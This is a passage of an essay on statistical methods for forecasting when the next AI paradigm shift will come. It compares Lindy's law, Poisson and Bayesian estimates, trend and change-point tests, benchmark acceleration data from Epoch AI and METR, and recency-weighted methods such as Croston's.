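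Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his formula applies to a dog picked at random or to all 24 together. He also cites larger tests, including one of the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his *Nature* article appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. Of the 313 world leaders in office on the day of the article, about 94.5% fall within the limits, assuming that nobody stays in power past the age of 100. Caves is unimpressed because the limits are so wide. For the musical *Cats*, they ran from 100 days to 415 years.

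Ord shows why these tests come out well and why that matters less than it seems. If we estimated everyone's remaining years once in every year of their lives, always by giving their current age, the estimates would be too low in the first half of each life and too high in the second. Half the estimates would therefore be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans, even though this is a terrible way to predict when a particular 80-year-old will die. Ord concludes that the rule is always well calibrated in this sense, but often inaccurate.

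If AI paradigm shifts came exactly every 20 years, someone who used Lindy's law every year would be too early half the time and too late half the time. So a balanced record of errors isn't evidence that the rule suits paradigm shifts. The rule also has to come close to the true median, and whether it does depends on the process that produces the shifts.

### When Lindy's law is accurate

Lindy's law suits one process that is quite plausible for AI. Suppose shifts arrive at a constant but unknown rate r, and a forecaster thinks every value of r from zero to some maximum K is equally likely. For a known r, the chance of no shift in t years is e^(−rt). Averaged over all the possible rates, it is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt). When t is large, this is approximately 1/(Kt), so the chance of no shift halves whenever the time doubles, which is the median form of Lindy's law.

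As with the geyser, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall while the true hazard stays the same. The law therefore does not require the reigning paradigm to become harder to replace as it ages, though some accounts suggest it does. This is probably the best defence of Alexander's method, since it means the forecaster need only be ignorant of the rate, not of everything about how AI research works.

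Lindy's law applies only if the forecaster takes seriously rates of paradigm shifts arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who is certain that shifts come at least once every 50 years on average should reject the law's long tail. Nine years after the transformer, the law gives a 2% chance that the next shift is more than 450 years away. At a rate of one per 50 years or higher, that chance is at most about one in 8,000.

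Ord also finds versions of the law for processes in which the hazard changes. If the hazard rises in proportion to the wait, but nobody knows how steeply, the predicted wait still grows with the time elapsed, though more slowly. The writer Nassim Taleb suggested another process, in which a thing's strength drifts at random and the thing ends when its strength falls to some minimum. In AI, the strength might be the dominant method's lead over its rivals, with a shift coming when the lead disappears.

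| Process | Chance of still waiting after t more years | Median further wait | For the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of unknown size | a/(a + t) | a | 9 years |
| Hazard rising in proportion to the wait, steepness unknown | (a/(a + t))² | 0.41a | 3.7 years |
| Strength drifting at random down to a minimum | √(a/(a + t)) | 3a | 27 years |

All three processes make the remaining wait proportional to the time elapsed, but their medians differ by a factor of seven. Assuming that the remaining wait equals the time already waited is therefore much stronger than assuming that it tends to grow with the time already waited. Even the weaker assumption is false if the hazard rises exponentially, as the risk of death does for adult humans.

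Gott derived his rule from a different assumption, that every order of magnitude of the total length is equally likely. He and Caves disagree about whether the rule follows from that assumption. Either way, Ord observes that data on similar cases will generally change the result, and the earlier gaps between paradigm shifts are such data.

### Bringing in the earlier gaps

Gott accepts that records of past cases can give better predictions than his formula. When his article came out, Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days. The formula predicted with 95% confidence that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Using the terms of earlier presidents, except the one who had served less than 127 days, narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding constitutional term limits and the odds of re-election and death narrowed it to between 226 and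 2,796 days, and Clinton stayed for 2,795 more.

The same can be done with the working list, whose completed gaps are 10, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Two years have now passed since 2024, so the two-year gap can no longer be used to estimate the remaining wait. Subtracting two years from each of the others leaves waits of 8, 41, 5 and 3 years, with a median of 6.5 years. Lindy's law, counting from 2024, gave a median of two years.

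Caves would also proceed this way if he thought the next interval would resemble one of the earlier ones. But four intervals are too few to represent all the possibilities. They imply, for example, that a shift is impossible in the next two years and that a wait of 20 years would be followed by exactly 21 more. A statistical model can fill these gaps, and the simplest is the Poisson process.

### Events divided by years

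The Poisson estimate of the rate is the number of events divided by the number of years observed. The working list has six advances, but the first doesn't count. The observation period starts in 1957 because that advance happened then, so it isn't evidence of how often advances occur. The other five happened in the 69 years between 1957 and 2026, a rate of 0.072 a year, or one every 13.8 years.

The gap from 1957 to 1967 consists of ten quiet years followed by a shift. At a rate of r shifts per year, the chance of ten quiet years is e^(−10r), and the chance of a shift at the end is proportional to r, so the gap contributes the term r × e^(−10r). The other completed gaps contribute similar terms. The open interval since 2024 contributes only e^(−2r), because it contains two quiet years and no shift. The product of these terms is r^5 × e^(−69r). This product, called the likelihood, measures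 how well each possible rate explains the record, and it is largest when r is 5/69.

Leaving out the open interval would give 13.4 years, the average of the completed gaps. The difference is small today because the latest shift is recent, but it can be large. In 2009, a forecaster working from the first two entries would have had one completed gap of ten years, followed by 42 years without another shift. Using only the completed gap would have given an estimate of one shift every ten years, compared with one every 52 years when all the observed years are counted.

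Treating the open interval as complete is also wrong, because it assumes a shift arrived in 2026. That would give six gaps in 69 years, an average of 11.5 years.

If shifts come at a constant known rate, as with the Geiger counter, and the average interval is 13.8 years, the expected wait two years after the last shift is still 13.8 years. Subtracting the two years to get 11.8 is another easy mistake. Under the constant rate, the current interval can be expected to last 15.8 years in all, longer than average, because it has already outlasted the very short ones.

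Long intervals also take up more of history than short ones. A random moment between 1957 and 2024 has a 64% chance of falling in the 43-year gap. The gap it falls in is 30 years long on average, more than twice the plain average of 13.4 years. Caves derives the general result that finding a process in progress is a reason to think it longer than a typical one. Gott's random visitor should therefore expect the interval around them to be longer than average, even before they learn how much of it has passed.

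### Allowing for an uncertain rate

Five events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the rate were exactly 5/69 per year, the chance of a shift within five years would be 1 − e^(−25/69), or 30%. A better calculation averages over all the rates that could plausibly have produced the record.

Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates before seeing the data, and multiplying it by the likelihood. For a Poisson process, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution. It has two settings, which behave like a number of events n and a number of years W, and its average rate is n/W. Each new event adds one to n, and each year of observation adds one to W. Averaging over the rates gives a simple formula for the chance of no shift in the next t years:

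(W/(W + t))^n

A standard prior for a Poisson rate, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is proportional to 1/√r. Its attraction is that it leads to the same conclusions whether the calculation uses the rate or the mean interval. It acts like half an event observed in no time at all, so for the working list n is 5.5 and W is 69. (Gott and Caves use "Jeffreys prior" for something else, a density for a total duration T proportional to 1/T.)

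The chance of a shift within five years is then 1 − (69/74)^5.5, or 32%. The median wait is 9.3 years and the mean is 15.3. The long-run average interval has a 90% chance of lying between 7 and 30 years. This range is wide because there are only five events, and it remains wide even if everyone agrees on the list and on a constant rate. It is about as wide as the spread in estimates caused by disagreement over which advances to count.

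### Laplace's rule

An older method, the rule of succession, gives nearly the same result. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If all mixtures are equally likely beforehand and S of T draws have been black, the chance that the next is black is (S + 1)/(T + 2). The formula counts one extra success (a black ball) and one extra failure, so it never gives a probability of zero to something that has not happened yet.

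The working list has five shifts in 69 years. If we treat each year as a draw, the chance of a shift in the next year is 6/71, or 8.5%. The chance of at least one shift in the next five years is 35%, if we update the estimate after each year without one.

But nothing in AI research makes a year the natural unit. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist counts the decade as a single draw and calculates a 2/3 (67%) chance of another quiet decade. Her assistant counts ten yearly draws and calculates 11/21 (52%). The rule gives them different answers because assuming that all values of the per-decade probability are equally likely is not the same as assuming that all values of the per-year probability are.

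As the draws become shorter, the chance of another quiet decade approaches one half. This is Lindy's law, which says that after ten quiet years the median wait is ten more. Ord finds the same connection in Laplace's urn, where a run of white balls has an even chance of lasting about as long again, even though the chance of drawing black never changes.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by using a Poisson process with a prior on the rate r proportional to 1/r, which has the same form whether r is measured per day or per year. For S events in T years, the chance of no events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S), which is the gamma formula with n equal to S and W equal to T. They call this the time-invariant Laplace's rule. Like the Poisson estimate above, it excludes an event used only to start the observation period.

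For the working list, this gives a 30% chance of a shift within five years. They also generally recommend adding one imaginary event, though their worked example with several earthquakes leaves it out. Adding it raises the chance to 34%, and the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event, gives a figure between the two. The choice of prior therefore changes the estimate by less than five percentage points when there are five real events, but would determine it almost entirely if there were none. Sevilla and Erdil say that adding an imaginary event is bad guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

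### Lindy's law as a constant-rate estimate

Lindy's law is a constant-rate estimate that leaves out every advance before the last one. If the record contains only the last advance, a years ago, the likelihood is r × e^(−ar), with one factor of r for the advance. Multiplying by a prior proportional to 1/r cancels that factor and leaves e^(−ar). This is a gamma distribution with n = 1 and W = a, so the same formula gives Lindy's law: the chance of no advance in the next t years is a/(a + t).

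The record starts with that single event, so by the reasoning used for 1957 it should not count. But if shifts arrive at a constant rate r and somebody arrives at a random time, as Gott assumes, the probability density for finding that the last shift was a years ago is r × e^(−ar). The random arrival supplies the factor r that would otherwise be missing, so this is exactly the likelihood above. Sevilla and Erdil note in a footnote that assuming an arrival at a random time has the same effect as adding one event. If the forecaster's timing was not random, this no longer justifies counting the event.

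The formula also explains why the mean wait is infinite when n is 1. For larger n, the mean is W/(n − 1). A second event makes the mean finite because it makes rates very close to zero much less believable.

In 2022, seven years after Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of another before 2030. They got 52% from the last earthquake alone, 62% from the last three without an imaginary event, and 56% from fourteen going back to 1906. The estimates are close because seven years was not far from the typical gap between such earthquakes. On the working list, the two years since 2024 are much shorter than the typical gap, so the methods give estimates that are further apart.

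The table applies the formula to the main choices. The rows with one advance use the 1/r prior and reproduce Lindy's law. The other rows use the Jeffreys prior.

| Advances counted | W | n | Chance within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning (2024) only | 2 | 1 | 71% | 2 years |
| Transformer only | 9 | 1 | 36% | 9 years |
| Deep learning only | 16 | 1 | 24% | 16 years |
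| Working list | 69 | 5.5 | 32% | 9.3 years |
| Working list plus backpropagation | 69 | 6.5 | 37% | 7.8 years |
| Working list without 2022 and 2024 | 69 | 3.5 | 22% | 15.1 years |

The full working list happens to give almost the same median as Alexander's estimate for the transformer, but it counts advances smaller than the one he was asking about. The last row is a fairer comparison, and there the median wait rises from nine years to fifteen and the chance of an advance within five years falls from 36% to 22%. Alexander forecasts a shorter wait because he omits the 43 years between 1967 and 2010.

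Discarding earlier evidence can also lengthen the forecast. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Caves calculates that the rule gave them a 10% chance of a title by 2005. If each of the 30 major-league clubs had the same chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One title can't show which figure was better, but the higher one takes into account the number of clubs, which Gott's rule ignores.

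The case for pooling all the advances depends on the rate being constant. If the rate has risen a lot, the old gaps make the estimated rate too low, and a forecaster should give them less weight or even, as Lindy's law does, none.

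## Testing whether the rate has changed

The estimate of one paradigm shift every 13.8 years assumes a constant rate from 1957 to 2026. If the rate changed during that time, the average may be wrong for every part of it. After its starting point in 1957, the working list has one shift in the 53 years before 2010 and four in the 16 years from 2010 on. Suppose shifts really came once every 50 years until 2010 and have come once every five years since. The pooled average would then be almost three times today's true interval. Because the average includes the decades before 2010, it would not fall below ten years until 2045, even if shifts kept arriving every five years.

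The alternative is to start the record again in 2010. Deep learning then marks the start and isn't counted, which leaves three shifts in 16 years, or one every 5.3 years. With the same Jeffreys prior, the chance of another shift within five years rises from 32% for the whole record to 61%, and the median wait falls from 9.3 years to 3.5. But if the recent gaps are short only by luck, this forecast puts the next shift too early.

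### The Laplace trend test

A simple test named after Laplace checks whether events fall late in the period. At a constant rate, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and the end, so the average date should be near the middle. For the working list, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Count the years from 1957 to each later shift: 10, 53, 60, 65 and 67.
2. Take their average, which is 51.
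3. Find the middle of the 69-year period, which is 34.5. The shifts fall 16.5 years later than this on average.
4. Work out how far the average would typically stray by chance. For n events in T years, its standard deviation is T/√(12n), which here is 69/√60, or 8.9 years.
5. Divide 16.5 by 8.9, which gives a test statistic of 1.85.

If the rate were constant, chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This two-sided p-value is borderline, since researchers often treat values below 5% as evidence against chance. The probability that the rate was constant is not the same as this p-value, because it also depends on how plausible a change was before anyone looked at the dates.

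Adding backpropagation in 1986 lowers the statistic to 1.58 and raises the p-value to about 0.11. Using backpropagation in place of the multi-layer perceptron, which is at least as defensible, raises the statistic and lowers the p-value to 0.02. One debatable choice about the early history of neural networks can therefore move the result to either side of the usual threshold.

Because the test uses only the average date, it cannot distinguish a gradual speed-up from a sudden jump in 2010. It would also miss a burst of shifts around 1991 with long gaps on either side. Finally, it cannot distinguish a real speed-up from an apparent one caused by hindsight in the choice of events.

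### Comparing one rate with two

A change-point model allows the rate to change abruptly at some date and then stay at its new level. Statisticians often teach it with the record of British coal-mining disasters that killed at least ten people. The record lists 191 disasters between 1851 and 1962, with about three a year until around 1890 and about one a year afterwards. Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman used it in a 1986 paper on Poisson processes with a change-point.

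To compare the two explanations, the forecaster first finds the single rate that best fits the whole record. The next step is to split the record at the proposed break and find the best rate for each part. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed dates under the two rates, divided by their probability under the single rate. If n₁ events fall in the T₁ years before the break, n₂ fall in the T₂ years after it, and n fall in all T years, the ratio is

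(n₁/T₁)^n₁ × (n₂/T₂)^n₂ ÷ (n/T)^n

The coal mines had roughly 125 disasters in the first 40 years and 66 in the next 71, so the ratio is far more than a trillion. It is clear without a subtle test that mining became safer, and disputes among historians over a few of the disasters would not change that conclusion.

The year 2010 is a natural break for AI, with one shift in the 53 years before it and four in the 16 years since. The likelihood ratio of a model with separate rates before and after the break to one with a constant rate is (1/53) × (4/16)^4 ÷ (5/69)^5, or about 37. Counting backpropagation as a second shift before 2010 lowers the ratio to about 13.

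| List | Laplace statistic | Two-sided p-value | Likelihood ratio for a break in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working list | 1.85 | 0.06 | 37 |
| Working list plus backpropagation | 1.58 | 0.11 | 13 |
| Backpropagation instead of the multi-layer perceptron | 2.28 | 0.02 | 37 |
| With smaller landmarks too | 1.73 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Working list without 2022 and 2024 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4 |

The last row matters most to a forecaster who, like Alexander, is waiting for a shift as big as the transformer. Only three such shifts followed 1957, and their dates provide almost no evidence that the rate has changed. The evidence for a faster pace comes largely from human feedback and test-time reasoning, the two entries that a historian in 2060 might merge with the transformer.

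### Choosing the break after seeing the dates

A ratio of 37 overstates the evidence for a change in rate, partly because two rates always fit at least as well as one. Putting the break in 2010 also inflates the ratio, because the shifts start to cluster there and no other date gives a higher ratio. A break in 2000 gives 6.5, and one in 1990 gives 2.3. Moving the break from just before deep learning to just after it lowers the ratio from 37 to 4.7.

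Choosing the break date after seeing the list of shifts makes a false alarm much more likely. If five shifts fell at random over the 69 years, the chance that at least four would land in the last 16 years is 1.2%. That is the right figure for someone who named 2010 before seeing the list. If the best break can be picked afterwards, the chance that at least one date gives a ratio of 37 or more in favour of a faster recent pace is about 6%. Adding backpropagation to the list lowers the ratio to 13, and the chance of finding a ratio at least that high is about 16%.

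Raftery and Akman's Bayesian approach treats the date of the break as unknown and averages over all the possibilities. On the working list, averaging over every break date between 1957 and 2026 reduces the ratio from 37 to about 5. That still gives each date its best-fitting pair of rates, which overstates the evidence for a change. Averaging over the rates as well reduces the ratio to about 2, if the prior for each rate is an exponential distribution with a mean of one shift every 14 years. The exact figure depends on that prior, but someone who began with even odds on a change would end at only about two to one in favour.

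A forecaster can avoid some of this penalty by choosing the break for a reason unrelated to the list, such as the arrival of a new kind of chip for training networks. The reason has to be one that would have seemed convincing without the dates, which is hard to guarantee because everybody already knows the field's history.

### Evidence from benchmark scores

Five shifts are too few to establish whether the rate has changed. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, provide more data because researchers use them to test the dozens of models that developers release each year. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has looked for a change in how fast the best score rises.

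Epoch's analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted trends to the 17 that set a new record. It compared one straight line with a line that bends once, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch reports as a 90% acceleration.

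A bent line, like a model with two rates, has more freedom to fit the data, so Epoch used standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The bent line still scored better, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 on one measure and a Bayes factor of 5.7 on another. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the records, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on the first measure and 80% on the second. The penalty treats the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, which may be too lenient because Epoch searched through thousands of dates. The 90% range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Many of the scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

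How much improvement a point on the index represents depends on the statistical model behind the scores, so a different scale could make the same history look straighter or more curved. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 85 to 100.

Epoch AI's first analysis also did not test any smooth curves, though Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. Its follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of trend on four measures. The researchers fitted each trend to the earlier results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved forward and repeated this. This is a better test than fitting the whole history at once, because a curve that only fits noise in past results will tend to predict badly.

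Progress clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, described below. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves of steadily increasing growth predicted the measures nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration is still uncertain.

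The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Developers may have trained models less heavily on the skills it tests, but it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may have accelerated less.

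### Evidence from the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the model usually works much faster than a person.

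METR (2026) published new estimates in January using a larger set of tasks. The time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. By the last estimate, growth since 2024 was more than twice as fast as over the whole series. METR gives a 95% range of 107 to 161 days for the estimate since 2023, but no range for the estimate since 2024.

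Part of this apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. With the earlier set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend although the models were the same. METR also had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, one of its creators passed on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the estimated completion times could distort the acceleration seen in 2025.

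Other problems affect the horizon estimates more than the trend. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, whereas horizons had doubled nearly six times between GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an independent reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), accounted for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The horizons changed a lot, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had its most skilled people attempt the hardest tasks, a bias that might matter more.

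The measure is also reaching its upper limit. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it will be hard to tell from this series whether the faster growth has continued.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broader objection that automatically graded tasks are tidier than real work. It cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of research task that models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company can't overturn a trend of several years, but they are a reason not to assume that progress on all useful work has sped up as much as progress on the benchmarks.

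### Faster progress and more frequent shifts

The case for faster progress on benchmarks since 2024 is fairly good. It says surprisingly little about how often paradigm shifts occur.

If test-time reasoning were the last paradigm shift for a hundred years, developers would still spend some years improving reasoning models, and benchmark scores would still rise faster after 2024 than before. The acceleration that Epoch found closely fits this pattern, with a jump when a new method arrived and a steeper slope as developers worked on it. A forecaster who already lists 2024 as a shift and treats the steeper slope as independent evidence of more frequent shifts is counting the same shift twice.

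The jump probably also explains why the best date for the bend in Epoch's first analysis, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. A bent line cannot jump, so it has to start climbing before the higher scores appear in order to reach them.

Progress can also speed up without any recognised shift. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did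 not cause it. The working list has no entry for this period.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace, though he accepts that public models alone could support that reading.

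The benchmark series are too short to show whether shifts have become more frequent. Epoch's starts in December 2021 and METR's in 2019, so each covers only two entries on the working list, human feedback and test-time reasoning. Testing for a change in the rate requires a comparison with the earlier pace, and neither series includes any of the 43 years between 1967 and 2010.

Faster progress may still affect the rate of shifts indirectly. If AI helps researchers try more ideas, they may find the next paradigm sooner. But if Alexander is right that success keeps laboratories from taking risks on untried methods, rapid progress would delay the next shift.

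### What to do with a borderline result

When a list has fewer than about ten events and the p-value is between 0.02 and 0.2, the forecaster should calculate a forecast under both explanations. For the working list, the chance of a shift within five years is 32% if the rate has been constant and 61% if the rate changed in 2010. The forecaster should not treat 0.05 as a cutoff, pooling all the dates when the p-value is above it and discarding the old ones when it is below, because the forecast would then almost double or halve depending on whether the list included the multi-layer perceptron.

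The dates of past shifts only weakly support a faster recent rate, so forecasters should decide how much weight to give it mainly on other evidence. Benchmark trends can be part of that evidence if they show that research has become more productive, but not if they only show developers getting more out of the latest shift. Forecasts that depend on an advance as large as the transformer should give the faster rate less weight, because the dates of advances that large show hardly any speed-up.

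The test is also worth repeating, because the result can change quickly with so few events. Another shift in 2027 would lower the working list's p-value to about 0.02 by the end of that year, while no shift by 2034 would raise it to about 0.21.

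## Giving recent advances more weight

When a reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that in 2007 Lindy's law would have predicted a 40-year wait, Alexander replied that the aim is to find the average time between breakthroughs. He would give recent ones more weight because "the regime might have changed". His essay, however, puts all the weight on the most recent advance.

The reply makes sense for a forecast made in 2026, but not for the one made in 2007, when there had been no shift for 40 years. Giving recent years more weight shortens the estimated interval only if shifts have been more frequent recently. Suppose that shifts and years both lose half their weight for every ten years of age. In 2007, the 1967 shift would have counted as a sixteenth of an event, and the estimate would have been about one shift every 220 years, compared with one every 50 years under equal weights.

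Giving recent advances more weight reduces the bias from old dates if conditions have changed, but makes the estimate noisier by relying more heavily on a few events.

### Weighting the gaps

The crudest method is to average only the last few gaps. The last three on the working list are 7, 5 and 2 years, which average 4.7 years. Including one more gap, the 43 years before deep learning, triples the average to 14.3 years.

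An average of three gaps is also very noisy. If shifts had come at random at a constant average rate of one every 13.8 years, the average of three successive gaps would fall between 4 and 29 years nine times out of ten. It would be 4.7 years or less about 8% of the time.

A gentler method gives each gap half the weight of the next more recent one. The two-year gap counts fully, the five-year gap counts half, and the gaps of 7, 43 and 10 years count a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth. The weighted average is 6.3 years. Even with an eighth of the weight, the 43-year gap contributes 44% of the weighted total, so the result still depends on the decision to leave out backpropagation. Including backpropagation lowers the average to 5.5 years.

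Neither method counts the two quiet years since 2024. Both also weight a gap by its place in the list rather than its age, so the latest gap would keep its full weight even if it had ended decades ago.

### Weighting events and years by age

Half-life weighting avoids both problems. A shift that happened *a* years ago counts as 2^(−*a*/*H*) of a shift, where *H* is the half-life in years, and a year of observation that long ago counts as the same fraction of a year. The rate is the discounted number of shifts divided by the discounted number of years.

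With a half-life of ten years, the shifts of 2024, 2022, 2017, 2010 and 1967 have weights of 0.87, 0.76, 0.54, 0.33 and 0.02, which add up to 2.5. The 69 years since 1957, weighted the same way, add up to (H/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−69/H)), or 14.3 years, where H is the half-life. Dividing 14.3 by 2.5 gives an estimated interval of 5.7 years.

Older years need to be discounted as well as older shifts. With a half-life of 20 years, dividing the full 69 years by the discounted 3.2 shifts would give an interval of 21 years, which is longer than the unweighted estimate even though the shifts cluster near the present.

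The table gives results for three half-lives. The last two columns again use the Jeffreys prior, and the range is for the long-run average interval.

| Half-life | Equivalent shifts | Equivalent years | Average interval | 90% range | Chance of a shift within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 5 | 69 | 13.8 years | 7 to 30 years | 32% |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 26.2 | 8.1 years | 3.6 to 22 years | 48% |
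| 10 years | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.7 years | 2.3 to 17 years | 59% |
| 5 years | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.2 years | 1.4 to 16 years | 69% |

A half-life of ten years gives nearly the same forecast as starting the record in 2010, but needs no cutoff date. Shorter half-lives lower the estimate and make it less certain. At five years, the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, because the estimate is based on the equivalent of fewer than two events.

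A short half-life also makes the forecast unstable. With a half-life of five years, another shift in 2027 would cut the estimated interval from 4.2 years to 2.9, while having no shift until 2034 would raise it to 12.7. With a half-life of 20 years, the estimates in the same two cases would be 6.4 and 10.9 years.

Giving recent advances more weight makes disputes over early history matter much less. With a half-life of ten years, adding backpropagation shortens the average interval only from 5.7 years to 5.6. But the estimate then depends almost entirely on the entries for 2017, 2022 and 2024, which are the hardest to judge because they are so recent.

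### Croston's method for sporadic demand

Companies that stock spare parts face a similar problem. A warehouse may go years without an order for a particular aircraft part, but the manager still has to estimate how often orders come. The standard method, which J. D. Croston published in 1972, keeps one running estimate of the size of an order and another of the interval between orders. It updates both only when an order arrives, and divides the first by the second to forecast demand per period.

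Each paradigm shift counts as an "order" for one unit, so only the interval matters. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, the new estimate is 0.3 times the latest gap plus 0.7 times the previous estimate. Starting at 10 years, the estimate stays at 10 after the first gap, jumps to 19.9 after the 43-year gap, and then falls to 16.0, 12.7 and finally 9.5 years. The final estimate depends heavily on the smoothing factor, since 0.1 would give 10.9 years and 0.5 would give 6.4. It also depends on the starting value, which still has 17% of the weight after five gaps with a factor of 0.3.

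Syntetos and Boylan, in *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, found a mistake in Croston's derivation of expected demand. His method forecasts too much demand on average because it divides by an uncertain interval. Suppose the estimate of a true ten-year interval is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years. The estimate is correct on average, but the corresponding rates of 20% and 6.7% a year average 13.3% instead of 10%.

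The usual correction multiplies the rate by one minus half the smoothing factor, here 0.85. An interval of 9.5 years implies 10.5 shifts per century, and the correction reduces this to 8.9, or one every 11.2 years. *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method* (2009) points out that the correction overshoots because it ignores how likely an order is in any given period, and that it can leave a larger error than the original. This is mainly a problem when orders are frequent. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2020) describe a variant in *Intermittency and obsolescence* that avoids most of the overshoot. On the working list it gives 11.0 years, so the difference hardly matters here.

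The other flaw in Croston's method is more serious for AI. The method updates only when something happens, so a long gap doesn't change its estimate. In 2009, after 42 quiet years, it would still have estimated one shift every ten years. *Intermittent demand* (Teunter, Syntetos and Babai, 2011) cites a petrochemical company where 54% of the parts in stock had seen no demand for five years. If its forecasts never fell, such a company would keep stocking parts that nobody wants.

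Prestwich and colleagues solve this by estimating the probability of an order in each period instead of the interval between orders. The estimate falls a little after every quiet period and rises after every order. For AI, with yearly periods, each new estimate is 0.97 times the previous year's, plus 0.03 if the year brought a shift. The factor of 0.03 is smaller than Croston's 0.3 because the estimate is updated every year rather than once per gap. Prestwich and colleagues cite a finding that dividing Croston's factor by the typical interval, here about ten years, makes the two methods similarly variable. Starting at 10% a year in 1957, the estimate would have fallen to 2.9% by 2009, or one shift every 35 years, and risen to 11.3% by 2026, or one every 8.8 years.

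This is half-life weighting in yearly steps, except for its starting value. Multiplying a shift's weight by 0.97 each year halves it in about 23 years.

Prestwich and colleagues think that even this correction reacts too slowly when a part becomes obsolete, because the forecast keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In their method, the forecast falls to zero in a straight line. That suits a part for a discontinued aircraft but would be a bad rule for breakthroughs. With a smoothing factor of 0.5 and an interval of ten years in 1967, the forecast would have reached zero in 2007, three years before deep learning.

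### When old data still help

Economists have studied this tradeoff more than anyone, because the relationships they forecast with often change abruptly. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that using only the data from after such a break is often a mistake, even when the forecaster knows the date of the break.

The expected squared error of a forecast includes the square of its bias and the variance that comes from having limited data. Adding older observations usually raises the bias and lowers the variance. In the simplest case, the average jumped once, by d standard deviations, and the amount of noise was the same before and after. With n observations since the jump, the error is smallest when old observations make up a share 1/(2nd²) of the sample, if this is less than one.

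Suppose there are four new observations. If the jump was one standard deviation, old observations should make up an eighth of the sample. That is about half an observation, so the forecaster may as well use none. If the jump was half a standard deviation, the best share is a half, or four old observations. Old data also help more if the noise has increased since the break.

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the date and size of the break, and Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several cases to compare methods. One method estimates the date of the break and discards everything before it. Another makes a forecast from each of many starting dates and averages them. With 100 observations and a small change in the effect of a predictor, averaging reduced the squared error by 7% to 21% compared with using all the data, depending on when the break came. Discarding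 the old data reduced it by 4% to 14%. When the change was twice as large, discarding did better, reducing the error by up to 60%, compared with up to 45% for averaging. When nothing had changed, averaging increased the error by about 3%.

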